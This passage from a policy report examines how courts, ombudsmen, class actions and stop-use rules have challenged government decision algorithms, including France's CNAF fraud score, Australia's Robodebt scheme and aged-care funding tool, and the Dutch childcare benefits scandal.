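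Ten more organisations joined in January 2026. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), Cnaf acknowledged the algorithm's discriminatory effects in an internal study from 2025. If the claimants describe the study accurately, it would be unusually strong evidence, because it comes from the agency that uses the algorithm. The claimants in the SyRI case had nothing comparable. The coalition also wants the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, whose answer would apply across the EU.

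In January 2026, Cnaf replaced its 2018 algorithm with a new one, whose source code it published on 15 January. La Quadrature du Net (2026) objected in its pleadings that, five days after publishing it, the fund filed a brief that still defended the secrecy of the current code. The claimants then asked for the 2018 version, which was in use when Cnaf made the contested decision. In its February filing, La Quadrature du Net reported that it had received no answer.

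The changes could be an improvement. Cnaf (2026) describes a charter for its use of algorithms and a new ethics committee that includes benefit claimants' associations and outside experts. In an April press pack, Cnaf (2026) calls the new model "more transparent". It also reports 29.2 million checks in 2025 and €508.8 million in detected fraud, up from €449.2 million the year before. These totals are weak evidence about the score because they cover all the fund's checks, and they predate the new model.

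Because the fund has replaced its 2018 model, a ruling confined to that model would concern a system no longer in use. A ruling on the new model would need evidence about it, which the claimants had little time to gather before the written phase closed at the end of January. Solidaires (2026), a trade union federation that published the coalition's statement, expected a public hearing that spring. Claimants can reduce the problem of replaced models by challenging the rules that govern every version, as the SyRI coalition did. But those rules have to exist in a form that someone can challenge, and an agency may run a score without any statute written for it.

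On 12 November 2026 La Quadrature du Net (2026) announced a separate suit along those lines. It challenges the protocols and legislation under which the police and benefits offices exchange information in local anti-fraud committees. The group says that the police can have someone's benefits checked without giving a reason, and that several thousand such checks take place each year. The complaint resembles part of the one against SyRI, which also objected that the agencies decided among themselves which data they needed and that no independent body reviewed the exchange.

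### What a court can order

The judgments differ less in the safeguards they favour than in the orders behind them.

| Order | Example | What it leaves unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Set the legislation aside | SyRI | Parliament can pass a new law that still allows something similar |
| Strike it down after a deadline | Hesse | The police keep using the system in the meantime |
| Declare the use unlawful | Bridges | The police decide how to comply |
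| Uphold the law but narrow its meaning | Passenger data | Every country has to change its own law and practice |
| Order disclosure | BOSCO | Somebody has to find the errors and get them corrected |
| Order changes to the system | K.W. v. Armstrong | The work can take years |

Detailed court orders on how to run a system come closest to the continuing oversight that Green and Mashaw want, but judges are cautious about issuing them. A judge can more easily tell whether an agency has tested a formula than how the agency should build one. French administrative judges sometimes order practical repairs to a digital service. According to the Conseil d'État's *Public services*, the court ordered the State to take several measures to guarantee normal access to the online platform for foreigners in France. That case concerned access, not a score, but a similar order could require an agency to provide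 a working way to appeal an algorithm's results.

### Late rulings and secret systems

Judgments usually arrive long after a system starts. The court set SyRI aside six years after it gained a legal basis. Civio waited almost seven years for its ruling, and the EU's rules on passenger data were six years old when the Court of Justice narrowed them. An interim order can limit the harm. In Idaho the judge barred the department from cutting budgets without adequate notice while the case continued. But claimants need strong evidence early to get such an order, and secrecy makes that evidence hard to obtain.

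Courts can make secrecy less advantageous by deciding which side missing information counts against. The Hague court did this when it treated the State's refusal to explain SyRI as a reason to rule against the State. If a judge instead inspects the secret evidence alone, the public is asked to trust the judge, just as it was asked to trust Britain's Independent Monitoring Authority over the DWP's advances model. The claimants can't point out what the judge has overlooked, and often only someone who knows what to look for can see a model's faults.

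A government can also respond to a judgment by improving the statute more than the system. A new law that required an agency to publish its indicators, appoint an advisory committee and write an impact assessment would address much of the SyRI judgment, but the model could still flag nine innocent people for every guilty one. The Hague court didn't test accuracy, and another court applying the same Article 8 standard need not either. Redrafting can still be a good-faith response. Germany's Constitutional Court explained what a lawful statute would need, so a legislature that followed its instructions was doing what the court had asked.

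### Which cases reach judgment

Well-known judgments are a poor sample of disputes over algorithms. Campaign groups have limited money and choose cases they think they can win, often against systems that already look bad. SyRI combined an unusually broad list of data with almost complete secrecy, and few governments would now defend both. Claimants also lose, as Bridges did at his first hearing and Loomis did when he challenged the COMPAS score in Wisconsin. Lists of landmark cases tend to omit claims that a court dismissed in a few pages or that the parties settled in private.

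The effects of a ruling are just as hard to estimate. The government stopped using SyRI after the judgment, but it had run only five projects under the legislation and might have dropped the system anyway. If an agency repairs a model because its lawyers have read the Bridges judgment, the repair doesn't appear in the case law. To measure either effect, someone would have to collect every challenge filed in a country over several years, including the unsuccessful ones, and compare what the challenged agencies did next with what similar agencies did without being sued.

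## Ombudsman investigations of government algorithms

The coalition that defeated SyRI needed lawyers, associations with the right to sue and nearly two years. A complaint to an ombudsman is free and doesn't require a lawyer. Ombudsmen can usually demand an agency's files, and many can open an investigation without a complaint. But they can't strike down a law or order an agency to switch a system off, so their findings help people only if others act on them.

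Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, currently Iain Anderson, handles complaints about federal agencies and has investigated several automated systems. The Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), which grew out of one man's complaint, describes his main power. If he concludes an agency acted unlawfully, unreasonably or unjustly, he can recommend changes and ask the agency to say by a certain date what it will do. His investigations can cover more than most court cases, because an agency can follow the law and still treat people unreasonably.

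### What many complaints reveal

Someone who reviews a single case usually starts from the agency's own rules. If a rule is wrong, even a careful reviewer who applies it correctly will confirm the wrong result. An ombudsman can compare cases and ask whether the rule makes sense.

Suppose an agency scores 50,000 people for home care, 5,000 of whom have Parkinson's disease, and the ombudsman receives 200 complaints. If complaints were spread evenly, about 20 would come from people with Parkinson's. If 80 do, the score may be underestimating the effects of the disease, or a patients' group may have told its members how to complain. Unlike an individual complainant, the ombudsman can find out by getting the scores of all 5,000 and comparing them with those of other people whom clinicians judged equally dependent.

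Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which requires job seekers to complete certain activities to keep their benefits, had a fault that was hard to see from one case. A 2022 change in the law gave officials more discretion over whether to cancel a payment. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that nobody updated the computer system, which went on cancelling payments for more than two years without an official considering the case. *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’*, in the activist newspaper Green Left, puts the number of automatic cancellations at 964. A job seeker who had missed an appointment would have had little reason to suspect that an official should have considered the case first.

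The Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful, according to Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Finds Cancellation of Income Support Payments Under Target Compliance Framework*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* acknowledges that the press had already reported failures in the system dating back to 2018.

### Robodebt

The Ombudsman's first investigation of Robodebt shows that this kind of oversight can fail badly. From 2015 the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, compared the earnings people had reported with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person didn't explain the difference, the software spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights and treated any excess over the reported amount as undeclared earnings. The department then claimed the benefits back.

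Benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight, so averaging produced false debts for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and honestly reported no earnings while she was on benefits. Averaged over the year, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights she was out of work. She would then have to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips several years old.

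After many complaints, the Ombudsman's office investigated and published a report in April 2017. The office criticised the department's confusing letters and poor support, and recommended improvements. However, it accepted that the debts were accurate based on the information the department had, and it didn't resolve whether averaging was lawful. Ministers cited the report to defend the scheme, which continued until late 2019.

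A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not comply with the law, and that officials had kept this advice from the Ombudsman and tried to mislead his office. The office had also accepted wording that officials proposed for its report. A power to demand documents is of limited use when officials hide documents that investigators don't know exist. The Commission therefore recommended a law requiring departments to assist the Ombudsman.

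Individual reviews had caught the error. From 2017, members of the tribunal that reconsidered benefit decisions rejected averaged debts in several cases. The department did not appeal, but it applied those decisions only to the people concerned and continued to average everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other claimants could not cite them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's later report, *Learning from merits review*, examines how agencies use such decisions. Robodebt is awkward evidence for both sides of the argument about case-by-case review, because the reviewers were right but their decisions had no effect on the system.

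The government conceded in court in 2019 that it couldn't lawfully base a debt on averaging alone, and it later settled a class action. The Ombudsman investigated again. barnoldlaw (2021), a law blog, quotes his account of a year of questions and formal information requests to Services Australia, the department's successor. This time the office drew on individual complaints about delayed reassessments, missing records, interest charges and bankruptcy.

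The Royal Commission made two recommendations about automated decisions in general. It recommended a legal framework that would let people seek a review, read a plain-language explanation and see the business rules and algorithms, so that independent experts could examine them. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government began consulting on a framework in late 2024. In October 2026, the Ombudsman's report on aged care found that the health department had complied with neither recommendation. One department could hardly have set up a government-wide auditor alone, so the finding is also a criticism of the slow progress on the promised framework.

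### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch National Ombudsman identified a serious injustice early, but the authorities were slow to repair it. The tax authority stopped childcare benefits for thousands of parents it suspected of fraud and demanded that they repay years of past benefits. A family could lose the whole year's benefit because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution.

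In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report on 232 families who had used the same childminding agency. The tax authority had stopped their benefits without adequate evidence against each family and had taken far too long to deal with their objections. The ombudsman called the treatment disproportionately harsh and recommended that the authority apologise and compensate the families. They waited more than two years for compensation. A parliamentary inquiry described the wider scandal as an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

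The 2017 report did not uncover the algorithm involved in the wider scandal. The data protection authority established in 2020 that the tax authority also used a risk model to choose which benefit applications its staff should check, and that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was Dutch. The 232 families had come under suspicion through their childminding agency, so their complaints gave the Ombudsman little reason to look for a model. People the model did select couldn't have complained about it, because nobody had told them about it. Complaints are a good way to find out that an agency treats people badly, but they may not show how it chose them.

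In Finland, an ombudsman's findings had more effect on the law. In 2019 a deputy parliamentary ombudsman criticised the tax administration for making automated decisions without a proper legal basis, partly because it was unclear which official was responsible for them. Legislation that took effect in 2023 allows an authority to fully automate a decision only if the case needs no individual judgement or an official has already made that judgement. This rule is close to Green's distinction between decisions that need discretion and those that don't.

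### How the aged-care tool works

In November 2025 Australia began using an algorithm to decide how much home care the government would fund for each older applicant. The Medical Republic's *Computers still decide who gets care* describes the procedure. An assessor interviews the person at home and enters information about mobility, cognition, daily living and wider circumstances into the Integrated Assessment Tool. The software turns the answers into scores, and fixed rules sort the person into one of eight funding levels. A second algorithm sets the person's priority in the queue.

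The levels run from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. A person placed one level too low can lose between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. The article mainly criticizes how the designers chose the rules. Experts estimated how much support each set of answers called for, and there is no public evidence that the resulting levels match people's needs. Ideally, the designers would have measured what care people with different answers needed and whether the care they received led to good results.

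The remaining human decision is mostly a formality. According to documents that the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law, an official called an assessment delegate decides each person's level but must follow the method set out in the rules. A notice for assessment staff, dated 31 October 2025, limited overrides to short-term programmes and residential care, and said assessors should not use them to change someone's level of continuing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4.

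The department wanted consistent and equitable results, and stressed in its talking points for assessment organisations that the algorithm drew on more than 22,000 assessments from a three-month trial in 2023. It had hired a consultancy, Taylor Fry, whose report is among the released documents, to review the trial data. Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data were good enough for a classification system that would run alongside human funding decisions. It did not review the model, and said that whether the system could replace a human decision-maker was outside its scope. It thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it affect funding.

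The data also had gaps. Assessors rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them, and fewer than 3 per cent of participants completed the depression scale. The low completion rate may be harmless, since assessors give that test only to people who meet certain criteria, but it leaves few cases for studying how depression affects the need for care.

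In the lead-up to its 2024–25 budget, the government decided to remove the override, according to Senate inquiry evidence reported in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Aged Care Guide reports that the Senate also heard the department had not consulted providers or consumer advocates before removing it.

### The October 2026 report

Complaints arrived within months. At first the Ombudsman examined the complaints but did not investigate the tool directly. Critics quoted in HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) found this distinction absurd. He then opened a formal investigation and published a 104-page report on 26 October 2026.

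The report concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the main reasons were that the law gave assessors no authority to replace a result, even one they judged clinically inappropriate, and that the published information didn't adequately explain how answers became results. The department had released details of the classification algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use them to reproduce a result. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports his harshest criticism, that the department had failed to understand, and perhaps still didn't understand, "key components of the legal framework it created".

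He also found that the government had given a misleading impression of the evidence, because the trials and consultations it cited concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, summarising a Guardian article, adds that there had been no meaningful consultation on the current model. The department had also failed to enforce the quality controls in its contracts with assessment companies, or to check that every assessor had the required clinical qualifications.

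Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a complaint from a family whose mother has a progressive neurological disease. The system gave her a wait of ten to eleven months despite her considerable needs. The Ombudsman also criticised the department for making too little use of such complaints to look for faults in the system.

He did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or estimate how often they were wrong. The best available figures come from requests for review, and they are weak evidence. Aged Care Guide lists 92 results that reviewers confirmed, 132 that they changed or set aside, 215 requests that people withdrew and 102 without legal standing. Reviewers changed or set aside 59 per cent of the 224 results they ruled on. But people with obviously wrong results are more likely to ask for a review, so the error rate among everyone assessed could be far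 lower. It could also be higher than the number of requests suggests, because a frail person may not know what level to expect.

The Ombudsman made ten recommendations. The most important was to change the law so that assessment delegates can substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department "noted" but did not accept this recommendation, and pointed to a narrower process for referring complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to start in January 2027, and has announced an independent review of both algorithms, due to report in the first half of 2027. Anderson doubted that referring cases to the department would be enough. In November a Senate committee also called for a human override, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*,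 and the opposition has introduced a bill to restore one.

### Does the remedy undercut the case against human review?

Green, Laux and others argue that institutions put too much faith in a person who can overrule the machine. In this case the ombudsman, itself an institutional safeguard, examined a system without such a person and asked for one. This is a problem for anyone who would abolish case-by-case review altogether. It is less of a problem for Green, who would let a person make decisions that need much discretion. Deciding what care a frail person needs is a good example.

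Aged-care assessors also have an advantage over many reviewers because they have been in the person's home. They may notice, for example, that she manages the stairs only because a neighbour helps her. The Colorado trial suggested that people improve on an algorithm when they have information it doesn't have.

The Ombudsman's findings don't show that assessors would use an override well. He didn't compare their judgements with the algorithm's, and he found that the department couldn't be sure all of them were qualified. Restoring the override without fixing that would give more power to people whose competence nobody had checked. Laux's principle of justification implies that the department should test assessors on cases with known answers before it restores the override, or at least at the same time.

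Overrides could also make the system less fair to people other than the one being assessed. HeadTopics reports that more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help by 30 June 2026. If an assessor moves one person up the queue, others wait longer, and they may include people with equal needs whose assessors were less generous. Overriding funding levels is also expensive. If assessors raised 10,000 people by one level at an average cost of A$10,000 each a year, the government would have to find another A$100 million a year or fund fewer people. The department's wish for consistency was reasonable, even though it removed the override before showing that the algorithm was accurate.

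A better design would record every override with a short reason and have independent clinicians recheck a random sample of results, including those that assessors did not change. If assessors kept raising the level of people with Parkinson's disease and the clinicians agreed, the department would know which rule to change. Even if assessors cannot override the algorithm, the department can ask them to record when they disagree, and could have done so from the first day. Those records would have given it much of the information it needed to improve the algorithm, though they wouldn't have helped the people already misclassified.

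An override could also give the public the false assurance that worries Green. The Ombudsman partly guarded against this by also asking for an independent review and a wider review of the rules. Assessors were already getting some of the blame when they had no control. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports criticism from the independent MP Monique Ryan that the department attributed inappropriate results to assessors, who could not correct them. This closely resembles Elish's moral crumple zone. An override would make it fairer to blame assessors when they should have used it, but they would still not be responsible for a bad rule.

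### Accepted recommendations and actual changes

Agencies usually accept the Commonwealth Ombudsman's recommendations, but they don't always carry them out. The Ombudsman's *Actions Speak* reports that agencies accepted 69 of 75 recommendations in full and rejected only one outright. An earlier follow-up, *Did They Do What They Said They Would?* (2022), reports that agencies had accepted 73 of 77 recommendations made between July 2019 and June 2021 but had implemented only 32. Some of the rest may have needed more time, particularly if they involved new software or legislation. Still, acceptance rates alone would greatly overstate the Ombudsman's influence.

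Agencies also accept recommendations most readily when they cost little. The employment department (DEWR) accepted the recommendations addressed to it in the second report on cancelled payments, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025). By then it had no legal defence of the practice and fairly little money at stake. The recommended aged-care override would affect the budget every year, and the department responsible for aged care only noted that recommendation.

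It is hard to tell how much the aged-care investigation achieved before the report came out. The Ombudsman has to let an agency respond to criticism before he publishes it, so officials probably knew of his criticisms when they released the algorithm's details on 6 October and when ministers announced a new review route on 16 October. But the government was also under pressure from a Senate inquiry, hundreds of complaints and an open letter from 21 politicians.

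The investigation was quick compared with the SyRI and BOSCO lawsuits, with a report less than a year after the tool's launch. But someone the algorithm wrongly placed in a low level in November 2025 would wait 14 months for the exceptional-circumstances route to open, even if it opens on time. For people with a progressive disease, that could be much of the time that home care would have let them stay at home.

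## Complaints and lawsuits brought on behalf of groups

People could complain about Australia's aged-care tool because they knew it had assessed them and could see the funding level it produced. Someone whom an algorithm selects for a fraud check, or leaves off a shortlist, often does not know that an algorithm was involved. Laws in several countries therefore let an organisation, or one member of a group, act for everyone affected.

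### Why individuals seldom sue

Courts generally hear only people who can show that a decision affected them personally. The two writers who joined the SyRI lawsuit couldn't show this, because nobody had to tell them whether the system had processed their data. Iwan-Sojka's *Legal Standing in Algorithmic Harm Cases* (2025) compares that case with Robodebt and concludes that such rules leave individual victims with few if any ways to challenge a risk model directly.

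Even people who know what happened may have lost too little to justify suing alone. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government recovered about A$751 million in unlawful Robodebts from about 381,000 people, or roughly A$1,970 each. A lawyer would probably have charged more than that to argue one case in the Federal Court. The first settlement of the class action allowed A$8.4 million for legal costs, about A$22 for each of those people.

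Discrimination is even harder to prove from a single case. Suppose a recruitment tool rejects 60 per cent of men and 70 per cent of equally qualified women. A woman it rejects can't tell whether it would also have rejected her if she were a man, as it did six men in ten. Even if she got the results of 100 men and 100 women, the gap between them could easily be due to chance.

### Who may act for a group

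| Route | Who can start it | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 80(1) | A non-profit data protection body that the people affected have authorised | A complaint or lawsuit for them, and compensation where national law allows it |
| GDPR, Article 80(2) | The same kind of body without authorisation, in countries that permit this | A regulator's decision or a court order, but not compensation |
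| EU Representative Actions Directive | Organisations that an EU country has designated to protect consumers | An order to stop, or redress such as compensation |
| AI Act, Article 85 | Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach | A complaint that the market surveillance authority must take into account |
| AI Act, Article 77 | Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies | Access to documents about a high-risk system and, if those aren't enough, a technical test |
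| Dutch Civil Code, Article 3:305a | A foundation or association whose statutes cover the interests at stake | A court order and, since 2020, damages |
| Australian class action | One or more members of a group of at least seven with related claims | A judgment or settlement for the whole group |
| Police super-complaint, England and Wales | Organisations designated by the Home Secretary | A joint investigation and recommendations |

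In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a dispute between a German consumer federation and Meta, that an association using Article 80(2) of the GDPR doesn't have to identify any particular person whose rights a company infringed. This removes the obstacle that stopped the two Dutch writers, but only in countries that have adopted the Article 80(2) option. Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has not adopted that option. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), its Supreme Court also stopped a claim on behalf of about four million iPhone users, because each of them would have had to prove damage.

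The Representative Actions Directive has applied since June 2023, and Article 110 of the AI Act lets organisations use it to enforce the Act. The Directive only covers traders that harm consumers. A consumer group could sue a bank over an unlawful credit score, but people claiming benefits or applying for jobs aren't acting as consumers, so many of the Act's high-risk uses fall outside the Directive. The uses it does cover won't produce many cases soon, because the EU has postponed most high-risk duties.

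Anyone can complain under Article 85 of the AI Act, including people the system never affected, but the article doesn't entitle them to a remedy. Article 77 may be more useful, because an equality body can use it to get documents that a claimant can't. If the documents don't show whether a system has violated rights, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test. For now, equality bodies can request little, because providers don't yet have to keep most of the documents.

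Police super-complaints concern patterns in policing, not the conduct of one officer or force. According to the government's page *Police super-complaints*, the Home Secretary designated sixteen organisations to file them in 2018. Individuals can't file, but an organisation without this status can ask a designated one to take up its concern. The police inspectorate, the College of Policing and the police complaints body jointly decide whether a complaint is eligible, investigate it and make recommendations. This can be slow. According to Kent Police, a charity filed a super-complaint about stalking in November 2022, and the three bodies answered it in September 2024.

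The super-complaint procedure would suit a biased algorithm that many police forces use. When tests found bias in police facial-search software, the government asked the inspectorate to inspect it without waiting for a super-complaint. Meanwhile, according to *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID*, the police reissued training and guidance to remind users of the manual safeguards against the bias. They were therefore still relying on case-by-case review while the inspection was pending.

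### Robodebt from the first complaints to the payments

By early 2017 many people were complaining about Robodebt, but the scheme continued despite the Ombudsman's report and the tribunal's rulings that year. On 19 November 2019 six people represented by the law firm Gordon Legal began a class action. They claimed that the government had been negligent and had unjustly enriched itself by taking money it had no right to. The firm worked on a no-win, no-fee basis and promised to pay the government's costs if the claimants lost. Justice Bernard Murphy doubted that anyone else would have funded the case.

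The parties settled in 2020, and Murphy approved the terms in June 2021. By then the government had promised to withdraw A$1.763 billion in debts and refund the A$751 million it had collected, and the court's declarations gave these promises legal force. The settlement added A$112 million, which included legal costs and mainly made up for interest. About 394,000 people shared it and received under A$300 each on average. The other 254,000 group members received no money but gave up their right to sue over the same events. Murphy thought most of them had weak claims, because officials had calculated their debts from payslips and bank statements instead of averages. He let only the 680 people who had objected leave the group at that stage.

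He also saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants had never seen, as Beach (2026) recounts in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. In September 2024 two group members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, sought permission to appeal against the settlement. They wanted to add a claim for misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew of, or were recklessly indifferent to, both the unlawfulness of their actions and the likely harm. The government agreed to a second settlement in September 2025. In her announcement as Attorney-General, *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Rowland blamed the scheme on the former Liberal government, so settling was probably easier for her than it would have been for the ministers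 who had run it.

| | First settlement | Second settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 2020 | 2025 |
| Approved by the court | June 2021 | June 2026 |
| Compensation | A$112 million, including legal costs | A$475 million, with legal costs on top |
| What members had to do | Nothing | Register |
| Payment to each person | Under A$300 on average | A$1,000 or A$1,750, or an individual assessment |

People whose money the government took can now get A$1,750 without proving any further loss. Those who repaid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had repaid, can get A$1,000 if they show the demand harmed them. Anyone who wants more can choose an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. Close relatives of people whose deaths Robodebt contributed to can also claim for their own psychiatric illness. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action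 settlement*, updated in October 2026, says the fixed payments should go out by March 2027 and the individually assessed ones should start in mid-2028, about thirteen years after the scheme began.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned members that they would get nothing unless they registered by 6 March 2026, though the court later accepted people who registered by mid-May. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people registered. Justice Jonathan Beach put the registration rate at about 34 per cent, which he considered neither impressively high nor troublingly low. He acknowledged that many members probably struggle with any bureaucracy. Any leftover compensation goes back to the government, so the government may have saved money when members found the form too difficult.

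The New Daily reports that the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, a figure that appears to include the A$1.763 billion in withdrawn debts, which the government had no right to collect. Information Age puts the compensation from the two settlements at A$587 million.

### Did the class action stop the scheme?

Fraser and Stardust (2025), in *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, interviewed 20 Australian litigators, advocates and scholars about lawsuits over automated decisions. They argue that the threat of liability moved the government on Robodebt when tribunal decisions, press reports, the Ombudsman and a Senate committee had not. That is fair to litigation in general, but the class action deserves only part of the credit. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in the month the class action began, but it made its concession in a separate lawsuit that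 Victoria Legal Aid had brought for one woman, Deanna Amato. That single well-chosen case seems to have played a large part in ending the practice, and the class action then won compensation for people who would never have sued.

The settlements did less to change how the government automates decisions. The 2021 declarations said when a debt based on averaging was invalid, and Beach's 2026 orders concern how money is distributed. Neither made the government test its other systems. The software that unlawfully cancelled job seekers' payments was doing so in 2022, while Robodebt claimants were receiving their first compensation. Fraser and Stardust add that the settlement produced no binding precedent. A class action can achieve more, as in Idaho, where a court ordered the state to correct its care formula and test it regularly.

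### Campaigns that aim at the system

The Dutch coalition that brought the SyRI lawsuit sued to end the system and did not seek compensation. Blokker (2026), in *Algorithmic Governance, the Dutch Childcare Allowance Scandal*, describes the lawsuit as part of a longer campaign. The organisations came together in 2016, requested government documents in 2017 and sued in 2018, alongside a media campaign called "Presumed Guilty". The two writers failed as claimants but were useful to the campaign because they could explain it on television. Privacy First, one of the organisations, told researchers that it normally gathers information, lobbies and campaigns in public before it sues.

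The lawsuit challenged SyRI, which was a different system from the tax authority's risk model for childcare benefits, so Blokker is wrong to present all this as a response to the childcare benefits scandal. The judgment can't be credited with exposing what happened to those parents or with compensating them. His account does establish that the coalition spent about two years on research and publicity before it went to court, and an organisation that copied only the lawsuit would miss that earlier work.

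Two more recent cases also challenge a system. One is the French coalition's case against the benefit fund's risk score. In the other, from the Netherlands, the campaign group Global Witness and the women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann complained that Meta showed some job adverts mostly to men and others mostly to women. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that this was indirect sex discrimination, but its rulings aren't binding.

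Iwan-Sojka thinks neither class actions nor public interest lawsuits can satisfy everyone. A class action can compensate individuals but leave the government's other algorithms unchanged, while a public interest lawsuit can remove a model without compensating the people it harmed. Since 2020, Dutch associations have been able to seek both compensation and a model's removal, though claims for damages have to meet stricter conditions.

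### Money and evidence

Group lawsuits need funding, and this affects which harms reach court. Fraser and Stardust found that litigators prefer claims that pay damages, because funders want a return. Discrimination claims usually pay little in Australia, and they are hard to bring over algorithms because the law developed with bigoted people in mind. One litigator said it was easier to prove that a hospital had been negligent than that it had been racist. So an algorithm that takes money from many people is more likely to be challenged in court than one that ranks an ethnic minority slightly lower for jobs, even if the second does more harm.

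Funders can also take a large share. Omni Bridgeway, which funded the reopened Robodebt case, asked for 15 per cent of the compensation, or A$71.25 million, after spending about A$5.9 million. It argued that nobody else would have funded the case, and Beach accepted that this was probably true. But its agreement had let it commit only A$2.3 million at first, plus the risk of paying the government's costs. Beach awarded it A$35 million, nearly six times what it had spent, though without the funder the claimants might have received nothing beyond the first settlement.

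The Robodebt claimants settled for A$112 million without the internal documents and for A$475 million once they had them. The two sums covered different claims, so the documents don't explain the whole increase, but they made the misfeasance claim possible. The documents became public only through a Royal Commission, and few algorithms will ever be the subject of one. Global Witness used a cheaper method, placing its own job adverts and recording whom Meta showed them to. Outsiders can't test a fraud score this way, because they would have to submit false benefit claims. *Opportunities and difficulties for strategic litigation to advance digital rights* lists further barriers for groups that sue large technology companies, including who has the right to sue and which country's courts may hear the case.

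### Groups nobody represents

An association can speak for tenants, disabled people or a religious minority because these groups already exist. An algorithm can also create new groups. Suppose an insurer's model sets higher prices for people who apply late at night from an old phone and have recently moved house. These people have never met and don't know what they have in common, and the group may change when the insurer retrains the model.

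Nikiforov (2026), in *Closing the EU Collective Redress Gap*, calls these inferred groups and argues that they bear most of the harm that currently goes uncompensated. He explains in a summary on the blog Transformative Private Law that members may not be consumers, which excludes them from the Representative Actions Directive, and that they are hard to identify for a GDPR claim. He proposes opt-out lawsuits, which include everyone who doesn't decline, and looser requirements for showing that an organisation represents a group. He would also add a right of representation to the AI Act and extend collective lawsuits beyond consumers.

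Robodebt supports the case for opt-out payment. The first settlement paid about 394,000 people automatically, while only about 125,000 registered for the second, though it offered each of them far more. But Robodebt also shows the danger of acting for people who haven't asked for it, since the first settlement ended the claims of 254,000 people who got no money from it. People with weaker links to the organisation representing them depend more on a judge to protect them from a bad settlement. In Australia the court appointed independent lawyers to argue for the members' interests, and a European version would need something similar.

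An algorithm can harm people whose data it never used. If a model trained on other people's records leads a council to close a clinic, the clinic's patients may have no data protection claim. Tennison writes in *AWO Report* that such harms are one reason for calls to give groups collective rights over data. She also cites the legal scholar Asaf Lubin's objection that collective rights could produce "unjust collectives", in which the majority's interests override those of the minority. For example, a patients' association might accept the closure of a clinic that few of its members use in return for longer opening hours at the others.

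## Penalties and stop-use rules

Robodebt claimants received compensation only after they had been harmed and had found a law firm. A government can instead make it a breach for a deployer to skip a required assessment, audit or test, even if nobody has been harmed yet. The deployer may then face a fine or a stop-use rule, which requires it to switch the system off until it complies. Neither has a strong enforcement record so far.

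### Comply or stop using it

In March 2024 the White House budget office, OMB, issued memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which covered federal uses of AI that could affect people's rights or safety. According to Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI*, an agency had to write an impact assessment before using such a system and end non-compliant uses by 1 December 2024. An agency that couldn't meet the deadline could ask OMB for a one-year extension, according to the consultancy ML Strategies. Agencies could also waive a requirement. At the General Services Administration, the chief AI officer granted waivers after a written determination and a request to the agency's AI governance board, according to its *AI compliance plan* (2025).

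The replacement memo, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), came four months after the deadline. It gave agencies another 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to bring uses in the new "high-impact" category into compliance. One-year extensions under the first memo therefore never ran their full term.

The new memo requires agencies to test a high-impact system before launch, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight, offer appeals and take feedback. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. If a use doesn't meet these requirements, the agency "must safely discontinue" it. A system can count as high-impact even if a person oversees the decision, but only if its output is a "principal basis" for that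 decision. The Justice Department relied on this wording in its inventory.

Intelligence agencies don't have to follow these practices, and the memo doesn't cover national security systems. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, though agencies should still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt out when possible.

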